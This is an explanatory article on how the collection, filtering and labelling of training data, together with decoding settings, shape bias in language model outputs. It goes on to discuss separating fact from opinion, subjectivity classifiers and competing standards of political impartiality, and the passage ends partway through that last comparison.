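# Bias and impartiality in AI training data: how the choice and labelling of data shape what models say

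## How training data becomes model behaviour

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers gather a large collection of documents, called a corpus, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit that text, rather than writing rules for its answers. Bias in the documents can therefore bias the answers, and so can bias in curation, which covers every choice developers make about data: what to collect, drop, repeat, rewrite or label. Impartiality here means treating the sides of a dispute by the same standard, though there are competing ways to define that precisely.

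### From web pages to an assistant

Developers follow much the same stages. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists them as data acquisition, pretraining, fine-tuning, preference tuning and inference, which is everyday use of the finished model. Many companies keep their data private, so one of the best sources on the process is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute. With the paper *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of the model for every stage.

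A training set depends partly on choices made by people other than the model's developers. Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation, uses software to copy web pages and gives the copies away. The Olmo team took 104 of its releases, running to the end of 2024, and added academic PDFs, computer code, mathematical pages and Wikipedia. Common Crawl supplied 76% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) in the final mix, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%. Website owners also influenced what the team collected. The team's own crawler, which gathered the PDFs, obeyed the files in which owners tell crawlers what to leave alone, and did not bypass paywalls.

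The developers then throw most of the material out. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Fixed rules removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too repetitive, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each document's quality by its similarity to a set of good examples, which included plain-language explanations and conversations with chatbots. The team favoured documents with high scores and repeated the best up to seven times. About 3.15 billion web documents ended up in the mix, about one for every eighty at the start.

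The team decided separately how much of each topic to include, and based much of that decision on an experiment. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them on a set of tasks, and calculated which mixture would do best. That mixture had a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. When the team changed the tasks, the recommended mixture changed too, so whoever chooses the tasks also influences how much of each topic goes into the training data.

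Pretraining, the longest stage, comes next. The model learns to predict each token in the corpus, which has 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, from the ones before it. The developers have already chosen the text and do not pick any answers during this stage. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into a model that answers requests. It usually starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case requests paired with good answers. The developer chooses the sets, but other people or models often wrote the answers. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes two fine-tuning mixes, of 67 and 79 sources, that include open, licensed and machine-written data. The example answers for the small model *ZetaGPT* (2026) came from GPT-4, so it learned how to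 answer from another developer's model.

Preference training comes next. Annotators, who may be paid workers or models, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Some developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. *ZetaGPT* includes this step. The Olmo team instead trained the assistant directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and finally trained it on tasks whose answers software can check.

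These later sets are small enough for a team to shape deliberately, which is hardly possible with billions of web pages. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports about 2.94 million example answers and 195,000 preference pairs for one Arabic–English model.

### Why a model reproduces the proportions in its data

Pretraining works by making one number, the loss, as small as possible. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the loss is

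L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position t. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to what the author wrote, and very high when the model treated it as nearly impossible.

Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that begin "The manager reached for", and that the next word is "his" in 60% of them and "her" in 40%. Let q be the probability that the model gives to "his", with the rest going to "her". Its average loss at that point is

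−(0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q))

With natural logarithms, the average loss is 0.69 if the model splits its probability evenly between "his" and "her", 0.98 if it gives "his" 90%, and infinite if it rules "her" out. If q is the probability it gives "his", the slope of the loss is zero where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. The loss is therefore lowest, at 0.67, when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the corpus.

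The same holds for any number of possible words. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities that is zero only when they are identical. Statisticians call a scoring method strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that strictly proper methods other than the logarithmic one also lead a language model to the proportions in the data.

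Those proportions are the ones in the text used for training, after curation. If the sentences with "her" are in documents that the developers include twice, the ratio of "his" to "her" becomes 60 to 80, and the best prediction for "his" drops to 43%, even though the wording of the documents is unchanged.

### How the choice of words can exaggerate a skew

A trained model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a separate procedure uses them to produce text. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token. Other methods sample at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature, T. If two tokens have probabilities p and q before the adjustment, their odds at temperature T are (p/q)^(1/T). At T = 0.5, for example, odds of 60 to 40 become 36 to 16, or about 69 to 31. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque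 and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to separate a model's own leanings from those of the sampling method.

| Setting | "his" | "her" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 55% | 45% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Only a sampling temperature of 1 reproduces the proportions in the training data. Lower temperatures are common because they make text more consistent, but they also widen any gap in the data between more and less common answers. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that temperature does not change what the model has learned.

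Developers often exclude unlikely words as well because, according to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), a long tail of them can derail a text. One method, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely words until their combined probability passes a threshold, and drops the rest. Suppose three one-word completions have probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and the threshold is 90%. The first two total 95%, so the third never appears, and the first two appear about 63% and 37% of the time. A view that one author in twenty holds would therefore be missing from the output if it depended on that third word.

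### Where practice departs from the arithmetic

Language models follow their training data closely but not exactly. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo model, with text the model wrote. For each of 220 occupations, they counted gendered words in sentences that mentioned it, then had the model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". Only 28 occupations leaned female in the corpus. The base model's output tracked the corpus, but women were usually even rarer in it, by 3 percentage points in administrative jobs and nearly 16 in farming, fishing and forestry.

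Temperature does not account for this gap, because changes in sampling settings and prompts explained less than 3% of the variation. Part of the gap may come from how it was measured. Thaler and colleagues excluded generated texts that mentioned both genders but counted every gendered word in the corpus, which could make the output look more lopsided than it was. Still, *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites 2017 work in which image-labelling models also showed more gender bias than their training sets.

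The arithmetic also treats each phrase separately, but a model uses the same internal numbers for all phrases, so what it learns from one affects how it handles others. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found this in speech translation, where models had learned a general tendency towards masculine forms rather than just the gender each noun most often had in the training data.

The effects of fine-tuning can be even harder to trace. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had successive versions of Olmo 3 write about workers of unstated gender. After fine-tuning, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times those in the base model, enough to turn an even split into 70% women and 30% men. Yet female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the fine-tuning data, and mentions of these occupations leaned male.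 The comparison is weakened by a difference in prompts, as the base model got an opening to complete and the later versions got an instruction. Still, simple counts clearly do not predict the outcome. Training on rewards can shift the proportions again.

The effect of decoding varies too. In one ordinary model, Che and colleagues found that greedy decoding raised the share of women in stories about workers only from 78.6% to 81.7%. But that figure pools many prompts. A greedy model gives the same story every time for the same prompt, so a reader who asks repeatedly about one occupation sees no variety. Raising the temperature may not restore variety. *B-score* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when asked repeatedly to pick a digit, still chose 7 about 40% of the time at a temperature of 1.5.

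Diffusion language models, a newer type that fills in blanks across a whole passage instead of writing from left to right, add another distortion. A common default method proposes a word for every blank and keeps the most probable proposals, so less probable words are less likely to be kept. In the model LLaDA, Che and colleagues measured an effect large enough to reduce an option's probability from 40% to 22%, even at temperature 1. The order in which the blanks were filled also mattered. LLaDA gave a 66% probability to a story's manager being a woman, but its default method produced a female manager in 21% of stories.

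### Four things that people call bias

Writers on AI use the word "bias" for at least four different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A sample can misrepresent a population. Thaler and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. Whether this is misrepresentation depends on the population being sampled, because women are half of humanity but a smaller share of the people historians and journalists chose to write about.

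A system can make more mistakes for one group than for another. In the best-known case, which predates today's chatbots, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classified photographs of faces by gender. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two standard collections of test photographs, which helps explain how such a gap could go unnoticed. On the second collection, a program that misclassified 1% of lighter-skinned faces and 30% of darker-skinned ones would still classify 95% of faces correctly.

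A model can also learn stereotyped associations. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) studied word embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017. Word embeddings are an older technique that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. In embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text, flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, and African American names were closer to unpleasant words than European American names were.

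Later language models showed similar patterns. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models texts in African American English without mentioning race. The five adjectives that the models linked most strongly to the writers included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These three also appeared in the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. Asking a model for its opinion may miss such associations. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in a Nepali setting and found more stereotyping in the sentences they completed than in the statements they agreed with.

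Slant is a systematic tilt towards one side of a dispute. For example, when people ask whether rent control helps tenants, a model might give four paragraphs of arguments against it and one sentence in favour. Every statement could be true, and no group need suffer more errors than another. Slant is also harder to measure than the other faults. Claims about occupations can be checked against labour statistics, and descriptions of a photograph against a correct label, but there is no comparable record of how much space each side of an argument deserves.

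### Why an accurate copy can still be partial

A model that matched its corpus perfectly would still not be neutral. *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post for Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP) by Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers behind the word-embedding study, explains why. Text contains harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasantness, as well as prejudice. It also contains facts about the world that may reflect past injustice, such as the share of women in each occupation, which the researchers could predict from word positions alone. A learning algorithm has no good way to tell these three apart.

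Narayanan concluded that removing bias from a model's representation of language would damage meaning, and that developers should instead control how a system acts on what it has learned. Hal Daumé III, commenting under the post, doubted the premise, arguing that being male is not part of what "doctor" means, however often the two go together. If Daumé is right, developers could weaken some associations without damaging meaning. Another reader, Harald Korneliussen, suggested that an article criticising the link between men and programming would probably strengthen that link in an embedding. This applies less to current models, which process whole passages and can learn that a writer is objecting to a claim.

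The corpus is also an uneven record of what people think. People who post every day have more weight in it than people who never write, and an article that a hundred sites reprint may count a hundred times or once, depending on whether duplicates are removed. Less than 2% of Dolma is in languages other than English, and the rules for Olmo 3's web pages kept only those in English, so disputes in Nepal or Brazil appear mainly as English speakers describe them. A crawler that respects paywalls will pick up a free pamphlet and miss the subscription journal that rebuts it, and a model that copies the corpus faithfully will copy that imbalance too.

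## Facts, opinions and the claims that fall between them

An uneven corpus does more harm with some claims than with others. A model that repeats what most articles say gives a correct answer when ninety in a hundred have the right year for an election, but a partisan one when ninety in a hundred call the winner a disgrace. Developers who want impartial answers therefore need to tell these kinds of claims apart, and both people and software often misclassify them.

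### A definition and six test sentences

A factual statement is one that evidence could in principle settle, whether or not it is true. An opinion rests on values or taste, so evidence cannot settle it. *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), a survey by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, uses much the same definitions. In everyday debate, people also use "fact" in a different sense, to mean a true statement.

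Six sentences about the minimum wage test how well the definition works.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Settled statistic | "The US federal minimum wage was $7.25 an hour in 2019." | Yes, and it is true |
| False statistic | "The US federal minimum wage was $12 an hour in 2019." | Yes, and it is false |
| Disputed causal claim | "Past rises in the minimum wage cost low-paid workers jobs." | In principle, but economists still disagree |
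| Forecast | "A $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment within five years." | Only afterwards, and only if the law passes |
| Value judgement | "It is unjust to pay anyone less than $15 an hour." | No |
| Report of an opinion | "The senator believes the minimum wage is too low." | Yes, from what the senator has said and done |

The two statistics are factual statements, and the value judgement is an opinion. The causal claim and the forecast don't fit clearly into either category. Economists cannot rerun the past without the wage rise, so they compare places or periods that also differ in other ways, and they reach different answers. The causal claim is therefore contested, meaning that informed people disagree about it, whether over evidence or over values. A model's answer that presents it as fact hides the dispute, while one that presents it as opinion implies that the studies are irrelevant.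 The forecast may also never be tested, because nobody can observe the law's effect if Congress doesn't pass it.

Pew put two statements in a "borderline" category for similar reasons. One was a forecast that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism, and the other was a claim that voter fraud had "undermined" US election results. Investigators can count fraudulent votes, but people can still disagree about how many it takes to undermine a result. Some of the statements that Pew classed as opinions are also mixed. For example, the claim that a $15 minimum wage "is essential for the health of the U.S. economy" is partly a forecast about jobs and prices.

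The last sentence in the table is a fact about an opinion. Its truth depends only on what the senator believes, so it can be true even if the belief is foolish. Journalists rely on this when they report a dispute over values without joining it, and a model can do the same. But an article that quotes five opponents of a higher minimum wage and no supporters is still slanted, even if every quotation is accurate.

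### How well people sort the statements

Pew surveyed 5,035 US adults in February and March 2018. Each respondent read five accurate factual statements, five opinions and the two borderline cases. Pew asked whether each was a factual statement "(whether you think it is accurate or not)" or an opinion "(whether you agree with it or not)". In each set of five, most people classified at least three statements correctly, a score that random guessing would reach half the time. Among people with high political awareness, 36% identified all five factual statements, compared with 17% of those with low awareness.

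The mistakes followed party lines. Among Democrats, 89% recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement, compared with 63% of Republicans. But 37% of Democrats wrongly called an opinion about a $15 minimum wage factual, compared with 17% of Republicans. People who mistook a factual statement for an opinion usually disagreed with it, so calling it an opinion often seems to have been a way of saying they didn't believe it.

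Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, tried to measure how much of the error was partisan. They reused Pew's ten clear statements and added two, in a survey of 2,500 Americans that the polling company YouGov ran in March 2019. Respondents sorted 59.9% of the twelve correctly, and 45.7% of respondents did no better than chance. The hardest item was "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old", which is false but still a factual statement. Only 26% classified it correctly. The researchers suspect that many of the others called it an opinion because they felt people were entitled to believe it.

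To separate the kinds of error, Mettler and Mondak scored accuracy by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones and dividing by twelve, counting anything below zero as zero. They scored partisan error on the same scale, by how many answers favoured the respondent's own party. They balanced the statements so that someone who called every claim friendly to their party a fact and every hostile claim an opinion would get six right and score zero for accuracy. On average, accuracy was 26.9%, partisan error 28.5% and all other error 44.6%. Guessing at random would produce about 11% for both accuracy and partisan error, so luck explains some of the measured partisanship but not most of it.

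People with more education, greater cognitive ability or more knowledge of politics and current events sorted statements more accurately, mainly because they made fewer non-partisan errors. Their partisan error was hardly different. Partisan error rose with the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party's politicians and the other party's, and it rose more steeply among Republicans than among Democrats.

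Twelve statements are a small sample, and the answer key is debatable. One was that the Islamic State group "lost a significant portion of its territory" in 2017, which Mettler and Mondak now consider borderline because "significant" is a judgement. But like the Americans, people in ten European countries had considerable trouble when Goldberg and Marquart (2024), in *That's just, like, your opinion*, asked them to sort six statements about the European Union.

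These results matter for training data because people label much of it. Hiring well-educated annotators should reduce random mistakes, but if annotators behave like the survey respondents, it probably won't reduce partisan error much. Detailed written rules might help, since the survey respondents had only a one-sentence definition.

### How subjectivity classifiers work

Software for sorting factual claims from opinions is usually a subjectivity classifier, which marks each sentence as subjective or objective. People first label some sentences by hand. Developers then fine-tune a pretrained language model on most of them and test it on the rest. Several recent classifiers use the labelling rules in Antici, Galassi and colleagues' *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (2023), which count a sentence as subjective if the writer's feelings, tastes or opinions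 influence its content.

This distinction differs from the one between fact and opinion. Under these rules, a false statistic and a quotation of someone else's opinion are both objective. A writer's statement of their own mood is also objective, because writers are the best authority on how they feel. Sarcasm makes a sentence subjective even if it contains a checkable claim. Alam and colleagues (2025) also point out that subjectively framed sentences can contain checkable claims, in their overview of CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software. A developer who used such a classifier to remove opinion from a corpus would keep false statistics and articles that quote only one side, and would lose some accurate reporting with a sharp tone.

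The labelling is difficult. In a pilot study, agreement among annotators who saw each sentence alone was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among those who also saw the surrounding article, it was only 0.38, apparently because clearly subjective sentences nearby made them suspicious of ambiguous ones. For the final set of 1,049 sentences, agreement was 0.51 at first and 0.83 after pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements.

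*Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity in News Articles* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2025 competition, which used about 14,000 sentences in nine languages. Systems were scored by macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes, subjective and objective. For each class, precision is the share of the sentences a system puts in that class that belong there, and recall is the share of the sentences belonging to that class that it finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 penalises a system that ignores one class. On the English test, a program that called every sentence objective would be right 72% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.42.

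| Language | Best macro F1, 2025 | Agreement between labellers |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Romanian | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Italian | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| English | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Polish | 0.69 | one labeller |
| Arabic | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | one labeller |
| Greek | 0.51 | 0.36 |

Disagreement between labellers limits how well any classifier can do, because its score depends on matching their labels. The English test had 300 sentences, each labelled by three people. The final labels were 215 objective and 85 subjective, and at those rates two people labelling at random would disagree on about 41% of sentences. The labellers' agreement score of 0.43 means they disagreed 57% as often as that, or on about 23% of sentences.

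How far disagreement between labellers limits a classifier's accuracy depends on why they disagree. Suppose each final label is the majority vote of three labellers. If they disagree only because of careless slips, which are equally likely on every sentence, each labeller is wrong about 13% of the time. The vote corrects most of these slips, so a perfect classifier would match the final labels about 95% of the time. If they disagree only because some sentences are so ambiguous that each label is a coin toss, nearly half the sentences must be that ambiguous, and no classifier could expect to match more than about 77% of the final labels. The best English system must have matched at least 81% to earn its score, so some of the disagreement probably came from carelessness.

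Much of the disagreement between labellers seems to come from ambiguity. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models, 165 online workers and three doctoral students (the researchers themselves) classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another most on the same texts that divided the humans, which careless mistakes would not explain. Agreement rose when the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, so some of the ambiguity was in the instructions rather than the texts. The study used political science categories and did not test labels for subjectivity, but the labelling problem is much the same.

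The Romanian result looks odd because the best system scored 0.81 even though the labellers had the lowest agreement in the table. The organisers sampled 300 sentences, but the test contains only 206. An agreement of 0.30 implies that the two labellers disagreed on about 93 sentences, and 94 are missing. The organisers probably dropped the disputed sentences, in which case the score measures performance only on the easy ones.

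Even the organisers' own examples are labelled inconsistently. One Ukrainian example, labelled subjective, reports that a vice-chancellor believes European regulation is not up to a task. Another, labelled objective, reports Donald Trump saying that Europe has a big problem with immigration. Both report someone else's opinion, so under the rules both should be labelled objective.

General-purpose language models can now separate subjective from objective text by following written instructions, but the results depend heavily on those instructions. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o-mini scored 0.54 in English with a basic prompt, 0.66 with a prompt based on the labelling rules, and 0.76 with those rules plus six worked examples. The word "subjective" alone is evidently not enough for a model to infer where the annotators drew the line.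 A smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.70. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) reports a score of 0.78 in English for the classifier in a tool for journalists and fact-checkers.

### What next-token training does with the distinction

Pretraining uses no labels of this kind, and its loss doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or who wrote it. Suppose a corpus has a hundred sentences about when a stadium opened, of which eighty correctly say 2019 and twenty wrongly say 2018. Another hundred sentences judge the stadium, with eighty calling it "a waste of money" and twenty "a good investment". In both cases the model learns to give the more common ending a probability of 80%. With greedy decoding, it will state the date and the judgement with equal confidence, even though the majority for 2019 reflects a public record and the majority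 against the stadium reflects who chose to write about it.

Ordinary web pages do not label their statements as true or false, so researchers who study false output have to make that distinction themselves. The mathematical analysis in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for instance, starts by dividing plausible pieces of text into valid ones and errors.

Whether a model attributes an opinion or states it as fact depends partly on whether its training text attributes it. If the text reads "Critics called the stadium a waste of money", the model learns to predict that judgement after "Critics called". If other sites repeat the judgement without attributing it to critics, the model learns to state it as fact. A government's phrasing can lose its source in the same way, which is one reason some people propose tagging each document with its source.

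The training loss treats facts and opinions alike, but the text contains many clues to the difference. Opinion writers use "I" and "should", choose loaded adjectives and attract rebuttals. A model must use these clues to predict the next word well, so it learns a good deal about what opinion looks like during pretraining. When Antici and colleagues trained classifiers on 731 English sentences, one based on word counts scored 0.55 and one built on a pretrained language model scored 0.75. But nothing in pretraining makes a model apply this knowledge by adding "critics say" to its own sentences.

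Some evidence suggests that models process judgements of fact and value in a similar way. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) recorded the internal activity of an assistant model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as it supported or opposed 175 value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They found the main direction along which this activity varied. They then had the model judge simple facts, such as whether "a" comes before "b", and found the direction that separated true from false. For the factual statements, the model's activity along one direction correlated almost perfectly with its activity along the other, with a correlation of 0.995.

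The researchers also pushed the model's activity along the first direction while it answered factual questions. This changed its answers, and it wrote plausible arguments for the false ones. On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when pushed towards "no" and cited their shared classification when pushed towards "yes".

The shared direction could instead reflect a general tendency to agree, since supporting a policy and confirming a fact both involve something like saying yes. The model had also been through post-training, so the result does not isolate the effect of pretraining. A more direct test of the stadium argument would be to train one model on a corpus with an unattributed opinion added a hundred times and another with the same opinion added ten thousand times, then compare how flatly they state it.

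### Tests of whether models separate belief from fact

Models also have trouble with reports of false opinions, such as the sixth sentence in the table when the opinion it reports is false. Suzgun, Gur, Bianchi and colleagues tested 24 models with 13,000 questions in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models were about 91% accurate at judging whether statements were true or false. But when a user wrote "I believe that…", these models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. When the false belief was a third person's ("Mary believes that…"), the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models.

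"Newer" in that study means GPT-4o, from May 2024, and later models, so much of its evidence is now several generations old. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) ran a similar test on ten openly available models, including the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family. Each question had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the right answer was always yes. They used 1,000 statements, half of them false, and 18 ways of expressing the belief.

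The problem persisted, but its size depended on the wording. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was instead 14 points lower for true statements.

The models seem to have made these errors because they checked whether the statement was true instead of answering the question asked. They mainly did this in about 43% of a sample of their written reasoning. When the statement was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the other answers. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81% for "believe" and similar verbs. So the models can tell a belief from a fact, at least in simple sentences, but by default they often do not. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed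 models, which may behave differently.

All of this concerns statements that are clearly true or false, so it is little evidence of whether a model recognises "taxes are too high" as an opinion. It still matters for labelling, because developers increasingly use models as annotators. A model might mark "Mary believes the Earth is flat" as false because the Earth is round. If Mary does believe this, the model has mislabelled a true statement.

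A statement can be correctly classified as a factual claim and still be false. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, a 2025 comparison of model fact-checking across languages, found that models were especially weak at checking claims presented as facts.

### Two opposite errors

A model can mistakenly present an opinion as fact or a fact as opinion. It makes the first mistake if it tells a user who asks about the economy that "unemployment is too high". Mettler and Mondak use the same sentence to explain the harm, arguing that a voter who takes it for a fact may see no need to find out what the unemployment rate is or how it compares with the past.

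A model may also present a settled fact as one view among several. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it might answer that some people say Hawaii while others disagree. That answer describes public opinion accurately but misleads, because official records show he was born in Hawaii. Once people treat a fact as an opinion, evidence can no longer correct them. Mettler and Mondak imagine a conversation in which one person puts unemployment at 10.5%, sees official figures showing 3.7%, and replies that everyone is entitled to an opinion.

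Measures to stop a model from treating facts as opinions tend to make it treat more opinions as facts, and vice versa. A model trained always to give both sides will present Obama's birthplace as disputed. Training a model to reject falsehoods can make it treat political opinions as errors, and some datasets meant to teach truthfulness have produced a political slant.

Elbouanani and colleagues report that, with the basic prompt, only 32% of the sentences GPT-4o-mini marked as subjective were subjective according to the human labels. If a developer used those marks to decide where to add "some people think", about two thirds of the additions would be wrong. With six examples in the prompt, that share rose to 69%, but the model found only 60% of the subjective sentences, so the other 40% would pass as objective. A developer has to choose how much of each error to accept, and for political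 claims that choice can favour a party. If the errors resemble those of the survey respondents, the opinions that pass as facts will mostly be ones the labellers share.

### Whether facts and values can be separated at all

Some critics reject the whole attempt to separate fact from opinion. Many ordinary words describe and judge at the same time. Calling a programme "wasteful" describes its spending and also expresses disapproval, and no rewording keeps the full description without the disapproval. Even a plain statistic involves choices. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and whether it should depends partly on its purpose. Nakamura and colleagues cite a related argument from content analysis theory, that texts have no "reader-independent" qualities because readers supply the meaning.

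Mettler and Mondak mention one such critic, Thomas Firey, who dismissed Pew's study as pseudoscience. They reply that Firey confuses facts with statements of fact, which can be false. This is a fair answer to that mistake, but it doesn't address the word "wasteful", and they accept his complaint about the phrase "a significant portion".

Labelling does not need a clean boundary between fact and opinion, just as a thermometer is useful even though there is no exact temperature at which water becomes hot. Several projects now grade subjectivity instead of forcing a choice. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) has language models divide their confidence between three labels for a news sentence: entirely factual, somewhat factual but also opinionated, and an expression of the writer's opinion. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) uses a numeric scale for whole texts. In its pilot study,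 annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.86, and all ten opinion pieces were rated towards the subjective end. News stories from the public broadcaster were rated as more objective, while ratings for those from a right-wing alternative outlet varied.

The correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. A third of the 60 pilot texts came from sources chosen to represent opposite extremes, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Correlation also doesn't measure whether annotators give texts the same scores. If one annotator always scored texts 20 points higher than another, their scores would correlate perfectly, but they could disagree about which texts fell above a fixed cut-off.

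A single scale has a more basic limitation, because sentences can fall in the middle for different reasons. "Past rises in the minimum wage cost low-paid workers jobs" belongs there because the evidence is disputed, while "The minimum wage is a shameful $7.25" belongs there because it attaches a judgement to a correct figure. The first calls for a summary of the research on each side, and the second for stating the figure and attributing the judgement to whoever made it. A developer cannot tell from a score of 50 out of 100 which is needed, but could tell from two separate labels, one for how far evidence could settle the claim and one for how far informed people agree about it.

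## What counts as impartial and how outputs are tested for it

Developers can use fact and opinion labels to identify what kind of claim a model is handling, but they need a standard of impartiality to decide how the model should handle it. People who call for neutral AI often have different standards in mind. A model can meet one standard and fail another, so a bias score means little unless readers know which standard was used.

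### Five standards

The simplest standard gives each side of a dispute equal space. The Fairness Doctrine, a looser rule that applied to US broadcasters from 1949 to 1987, required stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall (2025), in *AI's Political Architecture*, recounts the complaint that stations avoided such issues because they feared having to give airtime to anyone who wanted it.

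Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy includes a rule called due weight, under which editors give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. A view's popularity with the public does not count, so a common belief that scholars reject gets little room. On scientific questions this comes close to weighting views by expert support, but the result depends on which sources the editors consider reliable.

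Researchers who work with opinion polls often use public opinion as their standard of impartiality. By that standard, if 55% of adults favour a policy, a model asked about it many times should favour it in about 55% of its answers.

Developers often compare a model's responses to mirrored requests. If one user asks for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and another asks for one against, the model should help both equally well. This standard doesn't specify what either essay should contain.

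Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, proposes "maximum equal approval". As Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, defines it, an answer should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, and from the same percentage of each. People approve if they think the answer fairly includes their view, even alongside others. For a dispute with two sides, let a(y) and b(y) be the shares of each side that approve of answer y. The best answer is the one with

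the largest a(y), subject to a(y) = b(y)

Suppose 95% of one side and 60% of the other approve of a first draft, 70% of each approve of a second, and 85% and 80% approve of a third. The formula selects the second draft, although more people on both sides approve of the third. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. On that reading the third draft is best, because at least 80% of each side approve of it. A developer would have to choose between the two readings.

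Stray presents maximum equal approval as a way to quantify Wikipedia's due weight policy, but that policy bases impartiality on reliable sources rather than on the approval of people on each side.

Stray rejects another possible standard, that a model should never change anyone's political views. He does take the influence of models seriously, citing a 2024 experiment in which conversations with several models moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. A developer could train a model until such shifts disappeared, but the model would then have to withhold good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds. A shift in opinion therefore doesn't prove bias, because people may have heard a good argument.

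### Where the standards conflict

The dispute over the death penalty is mainly about values, while the cause of recent global warming is a settled scientific question. The table shows how each standard applies to both, assuming that 55% of the public would keep the death penalty and 70% accept that humans are the main cause of the warming.

| Standard | Should the US keep the death penalty? | Are humans the main cause of recent global warming? |
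|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Half the answer for each side | Half the answer for each side |
| Due weight | Space according to each view's prominence in reliable sources | Yes, with little or no space for denial |
| Match to public opinion | "Keep it" in 55% of answers | "Yes" in 70% of answers |
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | Equally good essays for and against | Equally good essays for and against |
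| Maximum equal approval | The account that most people on both sides call fair | The account that most believers and doubters call fair |

A model could come close to meeting most of these standards on the death penalty by setting out the cases for and against without giving a verdict. But if most academic writing on the subject opposes executions, an answer that follows due weight will lean against them, and supporters may reasonably ask why scholars' values should count for more than theirs.

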